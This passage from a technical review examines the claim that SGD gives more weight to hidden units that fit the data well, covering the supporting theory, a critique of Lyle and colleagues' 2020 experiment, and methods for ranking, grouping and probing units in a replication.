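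The effect depends on the size of a unit's outgoing weight relative to its incoming weights. The direction of the incoming weights determines what the unit responds to, and it turns at a rate proportional to $|a_j|/\|w_j\|$. This ratio is 1 for every balanced unit, so a large balanced unit turns no faster than a small one. The effect therefore requires units that differ in balance, as they do after ordinary random initialization.

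*Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) studies the same kind of imbalance between whole layers. They find that in nonlinear networks, unbalanced starting scales that make the earlier layers learn faster can speed up the learning of useful features, while in linear networks only balanced scales lead to rapid feature learning. Their results concern layers, not competition between units in a layer, but they suggest that starting scales can affect how soon units become predictive.

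This makes the 2020 claim harder to interpret, because a unit that happens to start with large outgoing weights could finish with both a large weight and a low summed training loss even if fitting the data well did nothing to increase its weight.

### Learning one direction at a time

The theory is most developed for networks that start with very small weights. A balanced unit turns at a rate that doesn't depend on its size, but a tiny unit takes a long time to grow. The units therefore have time to turn towards a few favoured directions while the network's output is still close to zero. The overview *Compressive Sensing* (2026) calls this effect early alignment and gives an example in which the units of a two-layer ReLU network point in only three directions after 3,000 steps.

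Units that point in the same direction carry the same information, so they fit the data equally well on their own. Their weights can still differ because some started larger or turned toward that direction sooner. If a network's units cluster by direction, a test that ranks them by weight could therefore show a link between weight and fit across clusters but not within them.

Alternating gradient flows (AGF), the theory of Kunin and colleagues, describes what happens next. It divides the units into dormant ones, which are too small to affect the output, and active ones. Training then alternates between two steps:

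- Each dormant unit turns and grows independently, at a rate set by its alignment with the current residual. The first to reach a threshold size becomes active.
- The active units adjust together until they reach a minimum of the loss. This leaves a new residual, which sets the growth rates of the remaining dormant units.

The loss falls in stages, and at each stage the network learns a feature that reduces the remaining error. A unit that becomes active late may still predict well on its own, since a feature that overlaps with what the network has already learned reduces little of the remaining error.

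Kunin and colleagues trained a network of 18 hidden units to add numbers modulo 20. They encoded each number as a shifted copy of a pattern made of three waves, with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the waves from strongest to weakest, at times that roughly matched the theory. The units divided into groups, one for each wave. Units in the same group had waves with different offsets and combined to produce the output. According to the theory, six units are enough to fit a wave as well as possible. A unit can therefore look weak alone but belong to a group that fits well, and sorting units by weight may split such a group.

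The units in that network used squares instead of ReLU and had three sets of weights that multiply together. This makes luck matter more, because the growth rate rises with the square of a unit's overall weight norm. If two units have the same fixed directions and start with norms of 0.02 and 0.01, the second has reached only 0.017 when the first reaches 0.1. The ratio of their norms has risen from 2 to 6, whereas for ReLU units it would have stayed at 2.

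It is unclear how far this applies to the 2020 experiment. Kunin and colleagues' proof that AGF matches gradient flow covers only a simple kind of linear network, in the limit of very small starting weights. They note that real loss curves often have no visible steps, and that the theory applies only to two-layer networks. *Compressive Sensing* also describes extending early alignment to deeper ReLU networks as a largely open problem.

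*A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin, 2026) gives a more general theory, which covers a broad family of deep networks trained with squared loss and weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Its bounds describe how generalisation changes layer by layer, so they don't predict which units in a layer gain weight.

### Gradient starvation

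With a cross-entropy loss, a feature that the network learns quickly can prevent it from learning others. For a binary label, the size of the residual on an example is $1/(1+e^{m})$, where the margin $m$ is the network's score in favour of the correct class. The residual is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.018 at a margin of 4. Once one feature has raised the margin to 4, any other feature in that example receives about 28 times less gradient than it would have at the start.

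*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In its simplified model, one feature appears in every example of a class and another appears in only some. The common feature slows the learning of the rarer one.

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) approximates a very wide network by a linear function of its parameters and divides what it learns into orthogonal features. The data and the starting network determine each feature's strength. One feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens for two weakly coupled features of unequal strength, in binary classification with cross-entropy and a small penalty on the weights. With squared loss, orthogonal features in the linearised network would evolve independently.

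In their first experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units on points in the plane. When a straight line couldn't separate the classes, the network used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that the horizontal coordinate was just enough to separate the classes, and the network used only that coordinate. The result was the same when they trained for longer, added common regularisers or switched the optimiser to Adam, a popular alternative to plain SGD.

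That result and the theorem both count against attributing the effect to SGD in particular. The theorem describes the minimum of a penalised loss, and in the linearised network that minimum is unique, so any method that reaches it gives the same responses.

A second experiment used coloured images of handwritten digits. The network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour agreed with the label in 80% of the examples in one part of the training data and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test examples. Ordinary training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training data and 23.7% on the test data. When Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the penalty on the weights with one on the size of the network's outputs, test accuracy rose to 68.4%, although they used the test environment to tune the settings.

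Colour was the better predictor in training, so the network's reliance on it is consistent with the first half of the 2020 claim, that SGD gives more weight to the parts of a network that fit the data well. This reliance is a counterexample to the second half if the claim is that these parts also generalise to data where the correlations have changed.

The features in this theory are directions in the space of all the network's parameters, so the theory makes no direct prediction about hidden units. Starvation could weaken or strengthen the link between weight and fit. If some units already respond to shape, they may keep small weights even though they predict fairly well alone, which would weaken the link. If starvation stops such units from forming, the units that might have learned shape will have small weights and poor fit, which would strengthen the link.

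### SGD as a Bayesian update

Another line of theory is closer to the Bayesian idea behind the 2020 paper. In a Bayesian ensemble, several experts predict the label, and each expert's weight is its posterior probability. After every example, we multiply each weight by the probability that the expert gave to the correct label, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. If SGD did this to hidden units, it would directly favour those that had predicted well.

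Benjamin, Pehle and Daruwalla (2024), in *Continual learning with the neural tangent ensemble*, show that SGD comes close to such an update, but for different experts. They consider treating the last layer as an ensemble and setting the output weights by performance, similar to the picture in the 2020 paper. They reject this approach because it is an inefficient way to get a small set of experts and doesn't specify how the earlier weights should change.

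Instead, they start from a reference network with parameters $W^{(0)}$ and move each parameter by a small amount $\Delta w_i$. If $z=\sum_i|\Delta w_i|$ is small enough, the new network's predicted probabilities are approximately a weighted average over experts, one for each parameter. Expert $i$ has weight $|\Delta w_i|/z$ and gives label $y$ the probability

$$p_i(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x,W^{(0)})\left(1+z\,\operatorname{sign}(\Delta w_i)\,\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x,W^{(0)})}{\partial w_i}\right).$$

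Each expert is thus the whole reference network with its predictions tilted in the direction that one parameter would push them. All the experts share the factor $p(y\mid x,W^{(0)})$, so it cancels when we rescale their weights. Before rescaling, the Bayesian update is

$$\Delta w_i\leftarrow\Delta w_i-z\,|\Delta w_i|\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_i},$$

where $\ell$ is the reference network's loss on the new example. This is a step of SGD on one example, with a separate step size $z|\Delta w_i|$ for each parameter.

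For instance, if two parameters have each moved by 0.05, then $z=0.1$ and each expert has a weight of 0.5. On the next training example, the derivatives of the loss are $-4$ and $-1$. The Bayesian update multiplies the changes by 1.4 and 1.1, giving 0.07 and 0.055. SGD with a step size of 0.005 gives the same numbers. The changes are then rescaled to 0.056 and 0.044 so that they add up to 0.1 again, and the experts now have weights of 0.56 and 0.44. For the training example after that, the step sizes are 0.0056 and 0.0044, whereas ordinary SGD would still use 0.005 for both.

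The match also requires batches of one example, no momentum (a running average of past gradients), and gradients taken at the reference network. The last condition is reasonable only if the gradients barely change during training, as in some extremely wide networks. In an ordinary network, they change a lot. When Benjamin and colleagues trained an ordinary network with gradients fixed at their starting values, performance fell quickly as the true gradients moved away from those values.

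They also describe a version for ordinary networks, in which the reference point moves with the parameters. If every parameter is offset from that point by the same amount, the update is SGD with a single step size, except that the average gradient is subtracted from each parameter's gradient. But in this version the experts change at every step, and their weights no longer add up the evidence from earlier examples.

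Even where the conditions hold, the result doesn't establish the 2020 claim. An expert's weight depends on how far a parameter has moved from its reference value, not on the size of a final-layer weight. An expert's predictions also include those of the whole reference network, so they don't show how well a hidden unit fits the data on its own. Benjamin and colleagues also note that posterior probabilities are the best ensemble weights only if the experts are independent and well specified, and that experts within one network aren't independent.

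## The original experiment, step by step

The growth equations give some reason to expect a link between a hidden unit's weight and how well that unit alone fits the data, but they also show several ways the link could fail. Lyle and colleagues looked for the link in an ordinary trained network. They describe the procedure in only a few paragraphs of an appendix, so anyone who repeats the experiment has to make a fair number of choices that the paper doesn't specify.

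### Ranking and grouping the units

They trained the 200-200-10 perceptron on Fashion-MNIST with SGD until convergence. They used ten seeds, which fix the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. The main text refers to a convolutional network when introducing the neural-network experiments, but the appendix shows that the grouped units come from the perceptron.

After training, they ranked the units in the penultimate layer separately for each class, by the absolute value of their final-layer weight to that class, and divided each ranking into twenty groups of ten. This gives 200 groups per network, and each unit belongs to ten of them, one for each class.

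The ranking ignores the sign of a weight, so the first group for "sandal" may contain units that respond to sandals and units that respond to boots and count against "sandal". This is reasonable, since both kinds help to identify sandals.

The appendix says that the ranking used the "norm" of the absolute weight, which usually means the overall size of a list of numbers. A unit has only one weight for each class, so here the norm is just the absolute value. If "norm" referred to all ten of a unit's weights, the ranking would be the same for every class, and there would be no reason to rank the units separately for each class.

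### Scoring the groups

Lyle and colleagues scored each group by fitting probes to its ten activations throughout training and adding up their cross-entropy losses. Suppose we save $T$ copies of the network during training, called checkpoints. If $h_S^{(t)}(x)$ is the list of activations of group $S$ at checkpoint $t$, and $q_t$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label, the score is

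$$\text{SOTL}(S)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_t\big(y_i\mid h_S^{(t)}(x_i)\big)\right].$$

The number of probes grows quickly. With 20 checkpoints and ten seeds, the experiment needs 40,000 of them, although each one is small.

According to the appendix, the probe predicts "the class of an input", which could mean two things. The probe might separate one class from the other nine, with 11 adjustable numbers and a loss of about 0.33 if it has learned only how common the class is. Or it might choose among all ten classes, with 110 adjustable numbers and a loss of about 2.30 if it has learned nothing.

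The choice of probe also affects what the result means. The first group for "sandal" contains the units with the largest weights for "sandal", and a one-class probe tests whether those units can recognise sandals. A ten-class probe also tests whether they can tell a shirt from a coat, and there is no particular reason to expect that from their weights for "sandal".

### Groups chosen in hindsight

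Lyle and colleagues formed the groups from the final weights and then scored the same units at earlier stages of training. At every stage, the first group's score is for the ten units that ended up with the largest weights, even though some of them may have had among the smallest weights when training began.

Summing each group's losses across checkpoints makes it hard to tell whether the good fit came before the large weights. Suppose one group has losses of 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 at four checkpoints, and another has 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15. Their sums are 0.65 and 0.80, so the first group has the better score. But the two groups fit equally well at the first two checkpoints, and their weights could already have moved apart by then. To find out, an experimenter would need each group's weight and loss at every checkpoint, but the published plots show only a weight and a total loss.

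We also can't tell from the summed loss whether a weight reflects a unit's whole history more than its final fit, because a group that predicts well at the end will often have a low summed loss too. Lyle and colleagues don't report comparing the summed loss with the final loss for these groups.

### The published result

The plots show each group's weight on the horizontal axis and its summed loss on the vertical axis, with separate plots for different classes. Lyle and colleagues report that groups with larger weights had lower summed losses. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* includes the same kind of plot for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and reports the same trend.

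Lyle and colleagues don't give a correlation coefficient in the text or the captions. In the captions, they describe the line through the points only as the general trend, without explaining how they fitted it. The published evidence is a visual pattern, so a reader can't tell how much of the variation in summed loss the weights account for.

The oval around each point marks a 95% confidence interval over the ten seeds, defined in the captions as two standard deviations in both weight and summed loss. If these are standard deviations between networks, the ovals show how much individual networks vary, and the uncertainty in the average of ten networks would be about a third as large.

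If each point is an average over the ten networks, the plots may also make the link look stronger than it is in any one network. For example, suppose the correlation between a group's weight and its standalone fit has a strength of 0.3 within a single network. Suppose also that groups of the same rank have about the same weight in every network, and that the remaining variation in fit is independent from one network to the next. Averaging over ten networks would remove most of that variation and raise the correlation to about 0.7. Only the first number describes how well weight tracks fit inside a trained network, so a repeat of the experiment should report the correlation for each seed separately.

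### What the description leaves out

Besides the type of probe, Lyle and colleagues don't specify several choices that could affect the result:

- They don't give the number of checkpoints or their spacing.
- They don't say which pictures they used to train the probes and which they used to score them. Scores on training pictures measure fit, while scores on new pictures would also measure generalisation.
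- They don't report the starting weights, so a reader can't check whether the units with the largest final weights simply started with larger ones.
- They don't define the weight of a group, which could be the average, the sum or the norm of its ten absolute weights. This affects the shape of the plot but not the order of the groups, because every unit in one group ranks above every unit in the next.
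- They don't give the step size, the minibatch size or the test for convergence, or say whether they used a penalty on large weights.

The spacing of the checkpoints can change which group has the lower total. The table gives invented losses for group A, which learns quickly, and group B, which ends with a lower loss.

| Passes through the data | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
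| Loss of group A | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Loss of group B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

With checkpoints after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 passes, A has the lower total (0.78 against B's 1.01), but with checkpoints after 8, 16, 24 and 32 passes, B does (0.36 against A's 0.41).

On their research group's publication page, Lyle and colleagues link to code, which may settle some of these points.

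### Whole networks in place of hidden units

In a companion experiment, Lyle and colleagues combined whole networks instead of groups of hidden units. They trained several multilayer perceptrons and convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST. The perceptrons differed in the number of layers and units, and the convolutional networks also differed in the size of their filters. A final linear layer combined the networks' class scores into the weighted sum $\sum_m w_m h_m(x)$, where $h_m(x)$ is the list of ten class scores from network $m$ and $w_m$ is that network's weight.

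They trained this combination in two ways. In parallel training, each network learns from its own loss, and its parameters $\theta_m$ follow the gradient

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_m}\,\ell\big(y_i,\,h_m(x_i)\big).$$

Only the weights $w_m$ learn from the loss of the combination. In concurrent training, the networks learn from that loss too, so the gradient for network $m$ becomes

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_m}\,\ell\Big(y_i,\,\sum_k w_k h_k(x_i)\Big) = -\,w_m\left(\frac{\partial h_m(x_i)}{\partial\theta_m}\right)^{\!\top} r_i,$$

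where $r_i$ is the list of the combination's residuals for the ten classes.

The factor $w_m$ makes concurrent training resemble the training of hidden units, because a network with a larger weight gets a larger gradient. Suppose two networks have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their combination gives the correct class a probability of 0.9. The residual for that class is 0.1, so the training signals for the two networks' scores are 0.08 and 0.02. In parallel training, the second network would learn from its own residual. If it gave the correct class a probability of 0.5 on its own, its signal would be 0.5, 25 times as large as in concurrent training.

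In both versions, networks with lower test loss received larger weights. Lyle and colleagues also report a strong correlation between a network's summed training loss and its test loss. They average the results over ten runs and again give no correlation coefficients.

The parallel version is especially useful because a network's weight doesn't affect how that network learns, so a large weight can't cause a low test loss, whereas it might for the grouped hidden units. This doesn't show that SGD is responsible, since any method that trained the final layer well might give the better networks more weight.

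The weights differed more in concurrent training, which mainly trained the convolutional networks. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* suggests that these networks learn more easily and so gain larger weights early on. This fits the feedback in the growth equations, where a larger outgoing weight makes a unit's incoming weights change faster.

The result may not carry over to hidden units. The networks in the combination share no parameters, whereas all the penultimate units depend on the same first hidden layer. In parallel training, each network's own loss also limits the scale of its class scores, but nothing comparable limits the scale of a hidden unit's activation. Much of the pattern could also come from a difference between convolutional networks and perceptrons. If so, it would be weak evidence that the weights rank the networks correctly within either family.

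The companion experiment measures test loss, but the description of the grouped-units experiment doesn't mention scores on new pictures. The grouped-units experiment therefore supports a claim about fit more directly than one about generalisation. Inferring generalisation from fit relies on the correlation between summed training loss and test loss in whole networks.

The thesis describes its sets of architectures as small, but cites later work by Ru and colleagues that found the same relationship between summed training loss and final performance across much larger sets. According to the thesis, they used summed loss to predict which architectures would perform best. Ru is also an author of the 2020 paper. The later work supports the link between training speed and generalisation, but it doesn't test whether a final layer gives more weight to networks or units that learn quickly.

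### The reviews and the authors' caution

The NeurIPS referees were more comfortable with the linear results than with the step to neural networks. One referee pointed out that Lyle and colleagues interpreted two similar results differently. They presented the whole-network experiment as evidence that SGD favours models with low summed loss and good generalisation, but the grouped-units experiment as evidence of approximate Bayesian model selection. The referee was interested in the idea that SGD might perform a cascade of such selections among all of a network's subnetworks, but first wanted a more concrete connection to the marginal likelihood.

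This objection seems right. The hidden units train on the same pictures many times, and the experiment defines no prior or posterior for a group, so a group's summed loss isn't an estimate of a marginal likelihood.

Another referee objected that the experiments used only toy data, and asked for a comparison with other methods of pruning neural networks. That comparison is relevant because Lyle and colleagues interpret training with SGD and then pruning the final layer as approximate model selection. Their procedure for the grouped units doesn't include pruning, so the experiment doesn't show how the network would perform without the units that have small weights.

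In their reply, they said they had repeated the neural-network experiments on CIFAR-10 with similar results. They agreed that the analysis of neural networks is quite distinct from the linear results. They described the experiments as evidence that the same mechanism seems to operate in deeper models, and as a reason for further study. They considered a thorough comparison with non-Bayesian methods outside the paper's scope.

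The meta-reviewer, who summed up the conference's assessment of Lyle and colleagues' paper, was favourable overall but called the implications for deep networks "not quite convincing". The meta-reviewer also suggested comparisons with standard regularisers, such as dropout, which switches off random units during training, and a penalty on large weights.

In their blog post, Lyle and colleagues write that the weight of a feature in linear regression depends "to some extent" on how predictive it is, "modulo a bunch of assumptions". They conjecture that the same is true of the units in a network's penultimate layer.

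Two years later, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* puts the grouped-units experiment in an appendix, together with the theorem about regression weights, and keeps the whole-network experiment in the main chapter as a small-scale proof of concept. The appendix still concludes that SGD is biased towards functions that generalise well, even within a single network. But the chapter adds that dropout and penalties on the weights can break the relationship between training speed and generalisation. A first repeat should therefore train without them and add them later as a separate condition.

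There doesn't seem to be a published independent replication of the grouped-units experiment, although a paper on a related subject may contain one. The lack of one is a little surprising, because the original network is small enough to train on a laptop. The CIFAR-10 version comes from the original authors, so it isn't an independent replication.

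## How to group, rank and score hidden units

Anyone who repeats the grouped-units experiment has to decide how to rank the units, which ones to score together, and how to measure fit. A poor choice can create a false link between weight and fit or hide a real one, but most poor choices leave signs an experimenter can look for.

### Ranking the units

Lyle and colleagues ranked units by raw absolute weight, which ignores how much a unit's activation varies. Suppose unit A has a weight of 0.5 for some class, and its activation has a standard deviation of 4 across the training pictures. Unit B has a weight of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A typically moves the class score by 0.5 × 4 = 2 and B by 1 × 1 = 1, so ranking by raw weight puts B first even though A has twice the effect.

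With ReLU units, the scale of a weight is also arbitrary. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and constant by any positive number and dividing its final-layer weights by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) concludes that, in general, a quantity that changes under such rescaling is a property of the chosen parameters, not of the learned function. Raw weight is one such quantity. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that sigmoid and tanh units can't be rescaled this way, although their activations can still vary by different amounts.

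Ranking hidden units by raw outgoing weight depends on the scale of each unit's activation. Multiplying each activation by its own random factor between 0.1 and 10, and dividing the unit's outgoing weight by the same factor, leaves the network's predictions unchanged but changes the ranking a great deal. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its unit's activation gives a ranking that stays the same under this rescaling.

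A unit's final-layer weights are also partly arbitrary. Adding a constant $k$ to all ten of them adds $k\,h_j(x)$ to all ten class scores, but softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the probabilities don't change. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists this among the standard symmetries of neural networks. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) checks it numerically with ten classes and 100 random transformations that included such shifts. No probability changed by more than about $3\times10^{-14}$, which is rounding error.

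A unit's raw weight for a class can be misleading. Suppose a network has three classes, and unit C has weights of 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9 for them, while unit D has weights of 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1. C's weight for the first class is four times D's, but C barely affects the prediction because it raises all three scores by nearly the same amount. Subtracting each unit's average weight leaves C with 0 for the first class and D with 0.5.

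Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) show in *Neural Mechanics* that gradient flow never changes the average of a hidden unit's ten output weights. The residuals for the ten classes always add up to zero, so the changes to the ten weights do too. This is true for every minibatch, so plain SGD with finite steps doesn't change the average either. The average therefore comes entirely from the random starting weights. If those have a variance of 1/200, its size is typically about 0.02, so subtracting it (centring) probably matters little in a network like the 2020 one. Centring has no downside, though, and it matters more when the starting weights are large.

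Both corrections together give the contribution of unit $j$ to class $c$:

$$C_{cj}=\big|w_{cj}-\bar w_j\big|\;\mathrm{sd}(h_j),$$

where $\bar w_j$ is the unit's average weight over the classes and $\mathrm{sd}(h_j)$ is the standard deviation of its activation.

This ranking is also biased by how often each unit is active. A unit that is active on 1% of the pictures, always at the same level, has about a fifth of the standard deviation it would have if it were active on half of them. It may also predict poorly simply because it is rarely active. An experimenter should therefore record how often each unit is active and check that the link between contribution and fit holds among units that are active about equally often.

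Dead units, which are not active on any picture, need separate treatment under either ranking. A dead unit's final-layer weights receive no gradient, so in plain SGD they keep their starting values, and its activation gives a probe no information. If training has enlarged the other units' weights, the dead units end up at the bottom of the ranking with the worst possible fit. Suppose 20 of the 200 units are dead and fill the last two groups of ten. Even if weight and fit are unrelated among the other 18 groups, the expected rank correlation between them across all 20 groups is about −0.27. Theunissen (2021), in *Generalization in deep learning*, leaves dead units out when averaging over a layer, and a test of the 2020 claim should do the same.

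The claim is about weights, so a replication should report raw weight as well as contribution. If only raw weight correlates with how well the units fit the data, the result probably depends on how random initialization and training happened to scale the units.

### Forming groups

Sorting by weight makes the difference in weights between groups as large as possible, but it doesn't account for overlap in the information the units carry. The ten units with the largest weights for "sandal" may be near copies of one another, while the ten with the smallest may each carry different information. A probe could then do better on the bottom group even though its units are individually weaker predictors. Scoring each unit separately as well would reveal this, because units with larger weights would score higher individually despite the top group's lower score.

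Grouping by similarity deals with copies directly. The experimenter computes the correlation between every two units' activations over the training pictures, then clusters the units so that highly correlated ones fall together. The natural measure of such a group's weight is the standard deviation of its joint contribution,

$$\mathrm{sd}\Big(\sum_{j\in S}(w_{cj}-\bar w_j)\,h_j(x)\Big),$$

which counts five copies sharing one weight the same as a single unit with the whole weight. Clusters differ in size, however, and a larger one has an advantage in any probe, so each cluster needs comparison with random groups of its own size.

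Another option is to cluster the weight graph, in which units are points joined by their weights, into sets with strong connections inside and weak ones outside. Units in the same layer have no direct connections, so they are linked through the units they share in neighbouring layers. If those links include final-layer weights, the groups depend partly on the weights under test. Using only the incoming weights avoids this. Rescaling a ReLU unit also changes the strength of its links, so the experimenter should normalise the weights first, as *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) does before comparing units.

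Random groups are a poor way to look for a link between fit and weight, because averaging ten random units removes about two thirds of the spread in weight. They are more useful as a baseline.

Another method is to score each unit as a classifier, without grouping units. In *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers*, Davel, Theunissen and colleagues (2020) do this without training a probe. They estimate how likely a unit's value is for each class in one of three ways. The discrete version uses only the share of the class's training pictures that activate the unit. The continuous version fits a smooth curve to the unit's values before the ReLU. The combined version uses the curve when the unit is active and the share when it isn't. Bayes' rule then turns these likelihoods into class probabilities, and multiplying the likelihoods over all the units gives a classifier for the whole layer.

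On Fashion-MNIST, in a network with six hidden layers of 100 units, all three versions matched the network's accuracy in the later layers. In shallower networks, their results differed. The 2020 network has only two hidden layers, so a score based on whether a unit is on or off would probably miss some of the information the unit carries.

Davel and colleagues don't relate a unit's score to its outgoing weights, so their results don't test the 2020 claim. Their method is convenient for single units, but multiplying the likelihoods for several units assumes that the units are independent. Suppose a unit is active on 90% of sandals and 10% of every other class, and the probability of a sandal is 0.5 when it is active. An exact copy of the unit adds no information, yet multiplying the two likelihoods raises the probability to 0.9. A group of copies would therefore get a misleading cross-entropy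 loss, whereas a logistic probe can divide the weight between them.

Theunissen also measures what single units respond to, using each unit's precision and recall for each class. Precision is the share of the pictures activating the unit that belong to the class, and recall is the share of the class's pictures that activate the unit. The measure sums precision times recall over the classes. A unit that is active on all sandals and nothing else scores 1. A unit that is active on every picture also scores 1, although its activity can't distinguish one class from another. The measure describes how uniformly a unit treats the pictures within each class, but it doesn't measure standalone fit.

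Single units can also look worse than they are. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (Carbonnelle, 2022) reports experiments on artificial data with known clusters, in which training made units respond more to some clusters within a class and less to others. For example, a unit might be active on a third of all sandals and on nothing else. The best probe that uses only this unit to separate sandals from other clothing would lower the loss only from 0.33 to 0.24, but three such units that together cover all the sandals would allow perfect separation.

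Larger groups let such units combine, but they also make the groups harder to compare. Groups of fifty give only four points per class, and all of them may predict so well that their losses barely differ. Using single units gives 200 points, but many of the units may do little better than guessing. Groups of five, ten and twenty are reasonable sizes to try. A link between fit and weight that appears at only one of these sizes is probably due to chance.

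### Scoring a group

The most direct way to score a group is to keep the trained final layer, set the other penultimate activations to zero and compute the cross-entropy loss. But this loss depends by construction on the size of the weights, so groups with small weights would look like poor predictors whatever they had learned. For example, if a group gives the correct class a score 3 higher than each of the other nine classes, its loss is 0.37. If its weights were a tenth as large, the lead would be 0.3 and the loss 2.04, although the activations would carry the same information.

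A probe avoids this by learning its own weights. But a probe with a penalty on large weights, such as the logistic regressions in *Why2Speak* (2026), still depends on the scale of the units, because a unit with small activations needs large probe weights. Dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation before training the probe removes this dependence. The random rescaling described earlier is a useful check here too, since it shouldn't change any probe's loss.

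The probe should also be simple. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared how well linear probes and small neural networks could identify each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They also built a control task that gave every distinct word a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could do well only by memorising words. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

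| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more complex probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and over 21 points on memorisation. A linear one-class probe on ten units has only 11 adjustable numbers, so it can memorise little about thousands of pictures, and a low loss mostly reflects the units. A high loss is harder to interpret. A linear probe's failure shows only that the information isn't available in linear form (*Excess Separability*, 2026). This matters less here than in most probing, because the network's output layer is also linear.

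To separate fit from generalisation, an experimenter can train each probe on half of the network's training pictures, then score it on the other half and on the test set. The probe wasn't trained on either scoring set, but the network was trained on the other half. If a group scores much higher on that half than on the test set, it has units that adapted to particular training pictures. Scoring the probe on its own training pictures would confuse this adaptation with overfitting by the probe.

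### Final loss and summed loss

A group that learns early can have the lower summed loss and still finish with the higher final loss, as group E does in these invented losses of ten-class probes at five evenly spaced checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group E | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 4.19 |
| Group F | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 5.40 |

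Most of the gap between the sums comes from the second checkpoint, where E leads by 0.8.

Only pairs like this one can separate the two scores. E should usually have the larger weight if weight reflects a unit's whole history, as Lyle and colleagues conjectured, and F should if weight reflects only how useful the unit is now. An experimenter can find every pair of groups on which the scores disagree and count how often the group with the larger sum has the larger weight. If the scores disagree on few pairs, the experiment can't distinguish the two ideas, however strong the correlation is.

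The checkpoints have to cover the period when the groups are learning. Davel and colleagues noticed that their network had already learned a lot by the end of the first pass through the data, so they also measured it after minibatches within that pass. A sum that starts after the first pass may miss the period when the groups differ most.

### Baselines

Untrained ReLU units already carry information about the pictures, since each one computes a random combination of the values below it. Every group therefore needs a score before training, computed from the same ten units with their starting weights. If the top groups were already the best predictors before training, their lead at the end is weak evidence of what training did to them. A summed loss also includes this initial advantage, so any table of results should show the starting loss beside it.

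This is a stricter baseline than pure noise. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) used noise, training control probes on random numbers with the same variance as the real activations. Those numbers contain no information about the input, so almost any unit connected to the picture should beat them.

Comparing the top group with random groups from the same trained network shows whether the ranking matters. If fifty random groups have summed losses averaging 5.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a top group with a summed loss of 4.0 is two standard deviations better than average. If the standard deviation were 1.5, the same difference would be unremarkable. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) standardises its results this way because its two controls differed more in spread than in average.

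Control tasks need some adaptation for pictures. If each picture gets its own random label, a linear probe can't learn anything that applies to new pictures, so its accuracy on them should be at chance. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a ten-class linear probe trained on shuffled labels reached 10.6% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing and 63.6% for the probe trained on the real labels. This check helps catch mistakes, such as test pictures leaking into the training set, but we learn little about the units from it.

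A control more like the random word tags would be to sort the pictures into, say, 100 clusters by pixel similarity and give each cluster a random label. A group of hidden units that did well on this task would carry a lot of general information about the pictures, whether or not it concerned clothing. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses another control, which shuffles the real labels only among examples that share an unwanted feature. For clothing, that feature could be overall brightness, and the comparison would show whether a group can do more than tell bright pictures from dark ones.

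Ranking groups by selectivity, the real score minus the control score, can reverse the order given by the real score alone. Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's first layer had slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Subtracting the control score assumes that success on the control comes from the probe alone, which *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes. Its method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

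The 2020 claim is that groups with large weights fit the labels well. A group that fits the labels using brightness still fits them, so it is better to report the control score beside the real score than to subtract it. The untrained units and the random groups matter more here than the control tasks.

### Comparing networks, not groups

Ten networks with 200 groups each give 2,000 points, but these are far from independent, because groups in the same network overlap and were trained together. If the points were independent, a correlation as strong as −0.05 would arise by chance only about one time in forty. Here, a single unusual network could produce it.

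The independent unit of evidence is the network. For each class in each network, the experimenter ranks the twenty groups by weight and by loss and computes Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_{g} d_g^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

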